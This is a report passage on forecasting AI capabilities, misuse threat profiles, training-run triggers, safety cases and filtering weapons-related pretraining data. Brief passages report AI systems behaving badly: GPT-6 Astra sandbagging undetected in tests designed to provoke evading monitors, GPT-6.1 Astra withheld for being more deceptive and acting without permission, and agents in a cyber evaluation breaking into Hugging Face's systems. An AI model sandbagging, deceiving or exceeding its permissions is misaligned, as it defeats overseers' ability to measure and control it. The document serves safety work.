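**Trends in capability indices.** A capability index condenses many results into one number. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used two: a statistical summary of benchmark scores, and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. It extended each index in a straight line by release date, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the result into a test score. In trials on 38 existing models, the typical error for leading models was 8 percentage points with the benchmark summary and 9.5 with Elo, compared with 12 when forecasting directly from computation.

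They also forecast that in January 2026 models with simple tools would score 55 per cent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and models with the best public set-ups would score 66 per cent. A developer should therefore state what tools, prompts and effort its estimate assumes. The method uses a model's release date as a proxy for everything the industry improves over time, which makes it useful to outsiders who do not know how much computation went into training the model. It is much less suited to a company well behind the leaders, and it leaves out gains from giving a model more computation when it is used.

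**Expert forecasts.** Experts can consider questions that no curve covers, such as whether a written explanation could replace hands-on experience. For chemical and biological risk, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests structured methods such as Delphi. In Delphi, experts give estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. The institute recommends choosing people with expertise in both the science and security, and noting where they disagree. The developer should give the experts the proxies' results first, so that they estimate a change from a known starting point.

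These methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use at least two. If their estimates differ, the developer should report a wider range instead of an average, which would suggest false precision.

### A worked forecast

In an invented example, a proxy model scores 40 per cent on a hazard-related test with open-ended questions, on which guessing earns nothing. The planned run has ten times the proxy's effective compute. The developer has decided that a score of 65 per cent would call for extra safeguards.

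The developer works in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction, because adding a fixed number of percentage points per tenfold increase in computation would eventually take the score above 100 per cent. If the score follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent, like those of Zhang and colleagues, each tenfold increase adds the same amount, called the slope, to the log-odds.

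An older model with a tenth of the proxy's effective compute scored 23 per cent. Its log-odds are −1.21 and the proxy's are −0.41, so the slope is 0.8 per tenfold increase in effective compute. Two models are too few to give a reliable slope, so the developer uses the range it finds on related tests, 0.4 to 1.2.

| Slope per tenfold increase | Log-odds of the planned model | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|
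| 0.4 | −0.01 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 60% |
| 1.2 | 0.79 | 69% |

The central forecast is below the threshold, but the threshold lies inside the range. Any slope above about 1.02 would take the model past it. If every slope between 0.4 and 1.2 were equally likely, the model would have a 22 per cent chance of passing the threshold. The developer must therefore plan its mitigations before the run. If it waits for the finished model's score and the score is 70 per cent, it will be too late to filter the pretraining data.

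The effective compute is uncertain too. Suppose the tenfold figure came from five times the computation and a twofold gain in efficiency. If the gain is actually fourfold, the planned run has 20 times the proxy's effective compute, and even the middle slope gives 65 per cent. So a twofold error in the efficiency gain, which is hard to measure, would be enough to bring the forecast to the threshold.

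The estimate also depends on the type of test. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues correct for guessing by using (score − chance)/(1 − chance). With four options, a score of 40 per cent becomes 20 per cent. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds of the corrected score and converting back to a raw score gives only 52 per cent. A slope measured on raw scores no longer applies, so the developer would have to estimate it again using corrected scores.

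### From a test score to a risk

To estimate risk from a forecast test score, such as 60 per cent, the developer has to connect the test to how somebody might use the model to cause harm. A threat profile does this by setting out the chain of tasks that leads to the harm and how the model could help with each.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's appendix on chemical and biological risk gives three examples of non-state attackers: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The same model may be useful to one of these attackers and not to another. A trained virologist, for example, gains little from a textbook explanation that a novice would need.

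The appendix also describes the barriers attackers face. These can be technical, such as needing the tacit knowledge that scientists pick up in a laboratory; operational, such as obtaining equipment and passing suppliers' checks; or motivational, such as fear of being caught. A language model can explain a technique and suggest alternatives, but it cannot supply a laboratory. The institute considers detailed profiles necessary mainly for models that may extend what attackers can already do. For other models, a comparison with proxy models will usually be enough.

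Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice has to complete four tasks. Without the model, the chance of success is 50 per cent for planning, 10 per cent for obtaining materials, 2 per cent for the laboratory work and 20 per cent for delivery. If each figure assumes success in the tasks before it, the chance of completing all four is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent.

A model that raised success in planning from 50 to 90 per cent would raise the overall chance only from 0.02 to 0.036 per cent, though it would look impressive in a demonstration. Raising success in the laboratory from 2 to 6 per cent would raise the overall chance to 0.06 per cent. With ten such attempts a year, this laboratory improvement would increase the annual chance of at least one success from about 0.2 to about 0.6 per cent. A test of laboratory troubleshooting therefore deserves more weight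 in this profile than a test of planning.

The marginal risk is only the part of the 0.06 per cent that the new model adds to the risk from existing models. If existing models already raise success in the laboratory to 5 per cent, the chance of a successful attack is 0.05 per cent without the new model, so the new model adds only 0.01 percentage points. The developer then has to consider how much harm an attack could do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives special attention to agents that spread from person to person and to those without reliable medical countermeasures. For such agents, even a very small increase in probability could matter a great deal.

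The weakest step in this calculation is converting a test score into a laboratory success rate, because no formula turns 60 per cent on the test into 6 per cent in the laboratory. The best evidence comes from uplift studies, in which researchers compare how people perform a task with and without a model. The institute suggests using a model tested in such a study as a benchmark for others. In the invented case, 65 per cent might be the score of an earlier model that measurably helped novices. This would give the threshold some connection to real use, though one study of one model would be weak support for it.

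Likelihood also depends on how often the safeguards fail. A model might refuse every dangerous request in a small test and still answer a few among the billions it receives after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities will grow with the number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. Before the new model exists, a developer can apply this method to the proxy to learn how much protection to expect from similar refusal training.

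### Matching mitigations and keeping the record

The developer should set its criteria for choosing safeguards before it sees the forecast, or it will be tempted to move an inconvenient threshold. When a forecast is uncertain and might call for stronger safeguards, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing the model more often during development and expanding the planned mitigations.

In the invented case, the developer would build the data filter first, because it has to be finished before pretraining. It would schedule tests on intermediate versions of the model and write down in advance the scores at which it would pause. Refusal training and screening software can come later if the weights will stay private. If the developer intends to publish the weights, it has more reason to filter, even at a 22 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. Once it has chosen a filter, it has to repeat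 the forecast using trial runs on the filtered data.

For the invented case, the documents that the guideline lists might look like this:

| Practice | Documents | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, anticipate capabilities | Proxy models, the relevant capabilities and the expected difference | Proxy at 40%; ten times the effective compute; forecast 60%, range 50–69% |
| 1.2, create threat profiles | List of profiles, how the developer chose them and why they cover enough, plan for updates | Novice seeking laboratory help; review after each new uplift study |
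| 1.3, assess risks | An assessment for each profile; past predictions compared with outcomes, where available | Chance per attempt rises from 0.05% to 0.06%; main doubt is the link from test to laboratory |
| 2.1, choose mitigations | Criteria for matching safeguards to capabilities, and the case that they are adequate | Act if 65% lies within the range; filter ready before pretraining; trial results with the filter |

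A colleague could not repeat the calculation from these documents alone, so the developer should also keep the proxies' raw results, the runs behind the slope, the efficiency estimate and the names of the people who approved the forecast. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to assess how close they are to breaching a threshold, and this assessment is easy to add. In the example, the central forecast would reach 65 per cent with 1.9 times the planned effective compute, so the next model in the series would almost certainly cross the threshold.

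The U.S. AI Safety Institute considers it useful for a public version of the record to include the general method and broad categories of attackers, but advises caution about including detailed scenarios or risk estimates for specific scenarios.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, recommended in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that developers keep a track record of their capability predictions. This takes very little extra work if the developer dates each forecast, states it as a range and names the exact test and set-up. When the model is ready, the developer runs the same test in the same way and records the result beside the forecast.

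## How far such estimates have been wrong, and how to plan for error

Developers rarely publish both a capability forecast and its result. The best-documented case is still GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes two forecasts that OpenAI made from much smaller models trained the same way.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal computer code that was not in the training data. It fitted a scaling law to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and made its prediction shortly after the main run began. GPT-4's loss almost exactly matched the prediction. OpenAI also forecast the share of problems GPT-4 would solve on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python programs. For this it used models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, sorted the problems by difficulty, and made a forecast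 for each group. Most of these forecasts were close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

OpenAI admitted in the same report that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect. The model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was a good decision, given the odds. Larger models had been getting worse at this, apparently because they judged the bet by how it turned out. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, although extending that trend would have predicted an even worse score.

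The two successes came under favourable conditions. OpenAI had a family of small models built using the same methods, and a test that included problems those models could already solve. It published no comparable forecast for a dangerous capability.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers were already debating cases like Hindsight Neglect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. A developer who had only the smaller models would have predicted near-zero scores for the larger ones too.

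Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent, which looks like a sudden leap. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. In a large public collection of tests, more than nine in ten of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

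A better metric can help forecasters by revealing progress that a pass mark hides. But the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters for risk, because someone following a ten-step laboratory procedure may need to get every step right. A developer can forecast the success rate per step, which should change smoothly, and then convert it into the chance of completing the whole procedure. This conversion magnifies any error in the forecast. If the steps are independent and nobody can retry them, a 90 per cent success rate per step gives a 35 per cent chance of completing all ten, and 95 per cent gives 60 per cent.

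### Three recent surprises

Several recent trends and forecasts have turned out too low. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a November 2025 estimate that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies 5.9-fold growth over a year instead of 2.8-fold. The models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

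AISI had tested the 4.7-month figure by leaving out one model at a time, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a sensible way to check whether one unusual model is driving the estimate, but the range is much too narrow to use as a forecast because it was calculated on the assumption that the trend will continue. AISI itself warned that its curve was not a prediction, and said it was unclear whether the two models had started a faster trend.

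Expert forecasts have also been wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and experienced forecasters, reported a median forecast of 14 per cent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The score later reached 33 per cent. This is an error of 1.1 in log-odds, the scale used for the worked forecast in the previous section. The range in that forecast extended only 0.4 either side of the middle. An error that large would raise the invented model's score from the predicted 60 per cent to about 82 per cent, far above the threshold of 65.

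A very low test score is little help in forecasting later scores, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This test is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. If scores on a hazard test are as low as those in March, the developer should say that it has no usable forecast instead of predicting another score near zero.

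All three surprises come from hacking, programming and puzzles, where a computer can often check the answer and so provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Skill in laboratory biology may grow more slowly. Surprises attract more attention than forecasts that came true, so these cases probably exaggerate the usual error. Even so, a developer with no forecasting record of its own has some reason to extend its range further upwards than downwards.

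### Where the errors come from

A forecast based on training computation alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. The research group Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training computation, but it did better on most tests of reasoning and programming. Epoch attributes this to OpenAI getting better returns from extending post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pretraining run. An effective-compute figure based on the loss on web text would miss most of this improvement, so the developer has to measure the efficiency gain on relevant tasks after post-training.

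OpenAI has proposed industry-wide capability limits based partly on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, combined with other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

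A forecast can also fail because people, including attackers, use the finished model with better tools or more computation than the testers did. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time, and says that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

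Weak elicitation means the model has an ability but the testers fail to bring it out, perhaps through poor prompts or too little fine-tuning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of a model that cannot exploit one class of software flaw but can exploit others, especially if an attacker supplies the right documentation. In the worked forecast, if the proxy scored 40 per cent but could have scored 50 with better prompting, the central forecast rises from 60 to 69 per cent. A model may also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection in adversarial tests, which push the model to evade its monitors.

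Tests also become less informative when models score near the maximum. AISI has only six cyber tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with the token limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Such results show a model's minimum ability, but not how far the model exceeds it. The difference between 97 and 99 per cent is about 1.1 in log-odds, as large as the programming forecast's error, but on a small test it may reflect a single question.

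Better testing can reduce all of these errors, but it cannot rule out a break in the trend. A break can also occur without a new model. After AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in development. This version completed both of the institute's network-attack simulations, including one that no model had finished before.

### Margins, checkpoints and triggers

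MIRI suggested in 2024 that predictions and measurements of capabilities may be too uncertain to usefully guide decisions. The record since then partly supports this objection. But a developer can prepare for the top of the estimated range without knowing exactly where in it the model will fall. MIRI itself concludes from the uncertainty that developers should release powerful models in ways they can reverse, for example by keeping the weights private.

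During training, the developer can replace part of the forecast with measurements by testing checkpoints. It should act before a checkpoint reaches the threshold, because the model will keep improving before the next test. The safety margin therefore depends on how far apart the tests are.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the commentary *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's preparedness framework* preferred the shorter interval. It pointed to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computation. The assessment argued that some change over a threefold increase or less could therefore conceivably alter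 a model's risks.

The invented forecast from the previous section illustrates what this means for the margin. The threshold was 65 per cent, and the steepest plausible slope was 1.2 in log-odds per tenfold increase in effective compute. The alert score is the highest score from which the model could not pass the threshold before the next test, even on that slope.

| Increase in effective compute between tests | Largest expected gain in log-odds | Alert score |
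|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.36 | 56% |
| Fourfold | 0.72 | 47% |
| Tenfold | 1.20 | 36% |

The planned run had ten times the proxy's effective compute. If the developer did no tests during the run, the alert score would be 36 per cent, which the proxy had already passed with a score of 40. A test halfway through would raise the alert score to 56 per cent. If checkpoints follow the same curve as finished models, the model would score 54 per cent in that test on the middle slope, and training could continue. On the steepest slope it would score 61 per cent, above the alert score, and the developer would have half the run left in which to respond.

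The developer should lower the alert score further if attackers are likely to get more out of the model than its testers can. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends allowing for this gap when interpreting results. An allowance of 0.4 in log-odds, roughly the effect of the better prompting in the earlier example, lowers the alert score from 56 to about 46 per cent. The halfway test would then raise an alert even on the middle slope, so the developer should expect further testing mid-run and leave time for it.

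Developers need to prepare a checkpoint before they can test it fairly. They usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the model, so an earlier checkpoint can look weaker than a finished model trained with the same amount of computation. It also lacks post-training. The developer can take a copy, finish its training on a small scale, and test that. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests limiting the cost by starting with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that a capability is absent, and running more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear.

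A test is of little use if nobody has decided what to do about the result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early company policies all set conditions for halting development. MIRI wanted firmer "red lines", commitments to stop development or limit deployment if a model passed specific tests. A usable trigger specifies the test, the score, the action and the person who must take it. For the invented model, the developer might agree to pause the run at a score of 56 per cent on the halfway test until specialists have done a fuller evaluation, and to rule out publishing the weights at 65 per cent.

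A developer cannot wait for a trigger before filtering training data, so it has to decide from the forecast alone. In the invented case, the chance of crossing the threshold was 22 per cent. If crossing it without a filter would force the developer to retrain the model, preparing the filter in advance saves money on average whenever it costs less than 22 per cent of the cost of retraining. This calculation leaves out the harm an unfiltered model might do, which is a reason to filter at even lower odds. It also leaves out the loss of useful knowledge, so the developer has reason to choose carefully what to remove.

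### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows a trigger in use, though for cyberattacks rather than weapons or CSAM. Under the company's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below Critical, in February.

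On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training.

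OpenAI was right to act on "cannot rule out", because the stricter controls applied while it was still gathering evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts also watched it break into a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI had to build a harder test while deciding how to classify the model, which is a good reason to have one ready before training.

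OpenAI's announcements mention no forecast for Astra made before training, though the company may have made one privately. The warning of 7 August came from tests of a model that already existed. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, reports that many Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. If an early forecast had included the Critical level, OpenAI could have built more of these systems in advance.

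The same announcement described a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. The Astra result was part of the background to the pause, and so was a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer than two weeks and restarted it on 28 August.

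OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity during training if its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Capability triggers should likewise lead to a pause when there is doubt. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

### Safety cases for training runs

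A safety case combines the forecast, the test results and the planned safeguards in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. MIRI recommended in 2024 that developers provide independently assessed safety cases for the most severe risks, because nobody had a good way to tell whether a model had crossed a numerical risk threshold.

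OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

OpenAI's guidelines include several checks on the people who want a training run to go ahead. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and the training team must respond. Senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff leave a high-priority alert unanswered for too long. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for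 pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

These rules are also useful for capability estimates. A dissenting reviewer could ask why the range is so narrow, or whether the proxy's testers tried hard enough. An unexpectedly high checkpoint score could be treated as a problem that undermines the safety case, which would pause the run. However, the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI and face the same commercial pressure as the people who propose the run. The guidelines give auditors enough access to check the argument, but no veto.

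By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process and said a model needed a safety review before moving to each new stage. Drawing on press reports, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. He doubted the safety-case plan would be enough, but thought implementing it fully would be a great improvement.

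The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They deal mostly with models that act against their instructions, and less with people who misuse models. A safety case for CBRN misuse would have to start before pretraining, with the capability estimate and a decision about which documents to exclude from the training data.

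## Filtering weapons-related documents out of the training text

A developer that wants to keep weapons-related knowledge out of a model has to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions of others. It defines which documents count as relevant, collects labelled examples, builds a first filter that uses little compute and a second that is more precise, and decides how strict both should be. Then it replaces the removed text, trains the model and tests the model's knowledge.

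Two experiments from August 2025 provide most of the public evidence on how well filtering works. O'Brien and colleagues, whose results appear in earlier sections, trained small models and released their code. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is a much shorter account of a similar experiment at Anthropic, which used the company's own data.

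### Defining the target and finding examples

The definition of hazardous text should follow from the threat profiles. If the main worry is a novice who cannot get an experiment to work, filtering out practical laboratory guidance matters more than filtering out the history of old weapons programmes. The definition also has to settle borderline cases. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to label some of their documents and told it to mark doubtful ones as hazardous. They redacted the detailed criteria from their paper, and developers should probably do the same, because an attacker can use precise criteria to work out what to look for.

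Filtering seems to work for knowledge but much less well for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to fine-tune to answer harmful requests, and it was easier to prompt into answering them with many examples. They suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small set of documents but can learn to be rude or compliant from almost anything. This hypothesis is a good reason to define the target as particular facts and skills instead of "harmful text".

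Building a filter also requires finding labelled examples. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues could use two collections published with the WMDP test: 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge, which served as the hazardous examples, and 66,360 papers on general biology. The first collection includes the papers on which the WMDP-Bio exam questions were based, which matters when interpreting the team's results.

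A classifier trained only on scientific papers might not recognise the same facts in a lecture or a news article, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an article and an exam. A larger model labelled about 75,000 web pages. The researchers added papers from other subjects as further harmless examples, which gave them 198,184 documents for training the classifier and about 30,000 each for tuning and testing it. They kept all versions of a paper in the same set so the classifier could not do well on the test by recognising papers it had already seen.

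Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. For harmless examples, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For harmful ones, they put WMDP questions to a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. This method is quick and inexpensive, but a model's answer to an exam question does not look much like a web page or a scientific paper.

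People who know which nuclear documents are dangerous may not be allowed to say why. Anthropic faced this problem when it built a classifier for users' prompts with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the U.S. agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The company generated hundreds of concerning and harmless prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA. The agency checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. This procedure did not require the government to release classified material or the company to share its users' conversations. It could presumably work for training documents too.

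### Why one stage is not enough

In the invented dataset from the first section, 1,000 of the 1,000,000 documents are hazardous. A filter with a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent removes 950 of them and leaves 50. It also removes 9,990 harmless documents, so its precision is about 9 per cent.

A second classifier can check the 10,940 documents that the first stage flagged. Suppose it confirms 98 per cent of the hazardous ones and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The developer then removes 931 hazardous documents and about 500 harmless ones, and precision rises to 65 per cent. But 69 hazardous documents now remain, because the second stage cannot find those the first stage missed and wrongly clears some that it flagged.

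The solution is to make the first stage flag more documents. A first stage that flags 99 per cent of the hazardous documents and 8 per cent of the harmless ones would be a poor filter on its own, but the second stage corrects most of its mistakes.

| Invented filter | Hazardous documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Hazardous documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 50 |
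| Same first stage, then a classifier | 931 | 500 | 65% | 69 |
| Looser first stage, then the same classifier | 970 | 3,996 | 20% | 30 |

The last filter misses fewer hazardous documents than the single stage and removes fewer harmless ones. The second classifier, which takes more compute, has to process only about 81,000 documents instead of a million. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a harmless document that the first stage wrongly flags probably resembles a hazardous one, so the second stage is more likely than average to flag it too.

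How much the last 30 documents matter depends on how much a model can learn from a few examples. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied this with a 64-million-parameter model and children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the forbidden knowledge and deliberately let some Spanish stories through the filter. The benefit of filtering fell quickly when even a few got through. A language may be easier to learn from scattered stories than a laboratory technique is from scattered papers, so the experiment could exaggerate the problem for weapons.

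Shilov and colleagues propose a different method for cases where labels are unreliable. Documents labelled hazardous can change only a small reserved set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. Hazardous documents without that label also change mostly these parameters, so setting them to zero removes much of what the model learned from those documents too. In a test on Wikipedia's biology articles, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 per cent.

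### A blocklist followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built their first stage from a blocklist of technical terms. A language model extracted candidate terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers, then checked whether each was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in the two collections. The final list had 6,178 terms, and any document containing two or more of them went on to the second stage. Searching for fixed strings needs no GPUs, so this stage is practical for the roughly 410 million documents in their pretraining data.

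On their test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. Shilov and colleagues cite these figures as evidence of how imprecise a hazardous-biology classifier can be, but the figures describe the blocklist alone, on a test set in which more than a third of the documents were hazardous and many of the rest were other biology papers. The figures imply that the blocklist flagged about 69 per cent of the harmless test documents, whereas it flagged only 8.42 per cent of all documents in the pretraining data.

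O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the blocklist's precision on the real data because they would have had to label too many documents. Another of their filters allows a rough estimate. It removed documents that the blocklist flagged only if the second-stage classifier gave them a score of at least 0.5, and it removed 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the flagged documents were harmless, so the blocklist's precision on web text was closer to 11 per cent than 44.

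The second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on their labelled documents. It gives each document a score between 0 and 1. It can process only 8,192 tokens at a time, so the researchers split longer documents into pieces and flagged the document if any piece scored above the threshold. This is sensible if one dangerous page is enough to matter, but it makes long harmless documents more likely to be removed by mistake. If each piece had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a harmless book of 20 pieces would have an 18 per cent chance of removal.

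In random samples of the removed documents, most were scientific papers, as intended. But the filters also mistakenly removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, the Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. They also removed a set of French translation exercises, probably because the classifier's training text was all in English. A developer with a multilingual dataset would need labelled examples in every major language and cannot assume that an English blocklist has useful recall in the others.

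Filtering whole documents is crude even when the labels are right. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing the whole document can discard a lot of good data.

Creating and running the full two-stage pipeline took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. About half of this went on rewriting papers as examples for the classifier, which takes no more computation for a larger dataset. The computation needed for scanning grows with the amount of text, whereas the computation needed for training grows with both the text and the size of the model. The percentage would therefore be about ten times smaller for a model with ten times as many parameters and the same data. Filtering took a larger share of GPU time than of computation. The filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for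 about a day and a half, or some 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training one model.

### Choosing the threshold

If a classifier's score were a true probability p that a document is hazardous, the threshold would follow from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let M be the cost of missing a hazardous document and F the cost of removing a harmless one. Removing the document is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives

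threshold = F / (F + M).

O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105, chosen to remove about 5 per cent of the midtraining data. Chen and colleagues used 0.939, after trying several thresholds and looking at what the resulting models could do. The gap between these numbers overstates the teams' disagreement, because their classifiers' scores are not comparable and neither team chose its threshold by weighing missed hazardous documents against lost harmless ones. If taken literally, the first threshold would mean that missing a hazardous document is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one, and the second that losing a harmless document is about 15 times as bad as missing a hazardous one.

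The second approach is better where feasible because it measures what matters. It requires training a model for every threshold, though, so a frontier developer would have to use small trial runs like those for the capability estimate. The formula is still useful as a check. A developer that says missed documents are its main concern should be able to explain why it chose a high threshold.

### Replacing what the filter removed

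Removing 8 per cent of a dataset shrinks it and changes its mix, since most of the removed documents are scientific. If the developer then finds that the model is worse at biology, the cause could be the missing hazardous documents, the smaller dataset or the overall reduction in scientific text.

O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, by repeating a little of the filtered models' data. For one of their filters, they also replaced the documents removed from the midtraining data with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. Chen and colleagues started with a larger pool of documents than they needed, so that their filtered and unfiltered datasets could have the same number of examples.

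Each of O'Brien's models had 6.9 billion parameters and took about five days to train on 128 GPUs. Everything except the data was the same, so the researchers could attribute large differences between the models to the filter. The computing for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000, which may explain why so few groups outside companies have tried such experiments.

### What the filtered models knew

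O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two filters. The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but added the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96 per cent of the documents. The name "weak" is slightly misleading, because the two filters differed only in midtraining. A third version used the classifier in both stages.

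The researchers tested the models on the two versions of WMDP-Bio described in the first section, one with 868 multiple-choice questions and one with 1,076 questions for which the model rates each answer separately. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on either version. They measured general ability by averaging scores on four standard tests, which cover academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning, predicting the last word of a passage and choosing sensible continuations.

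| Training data | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
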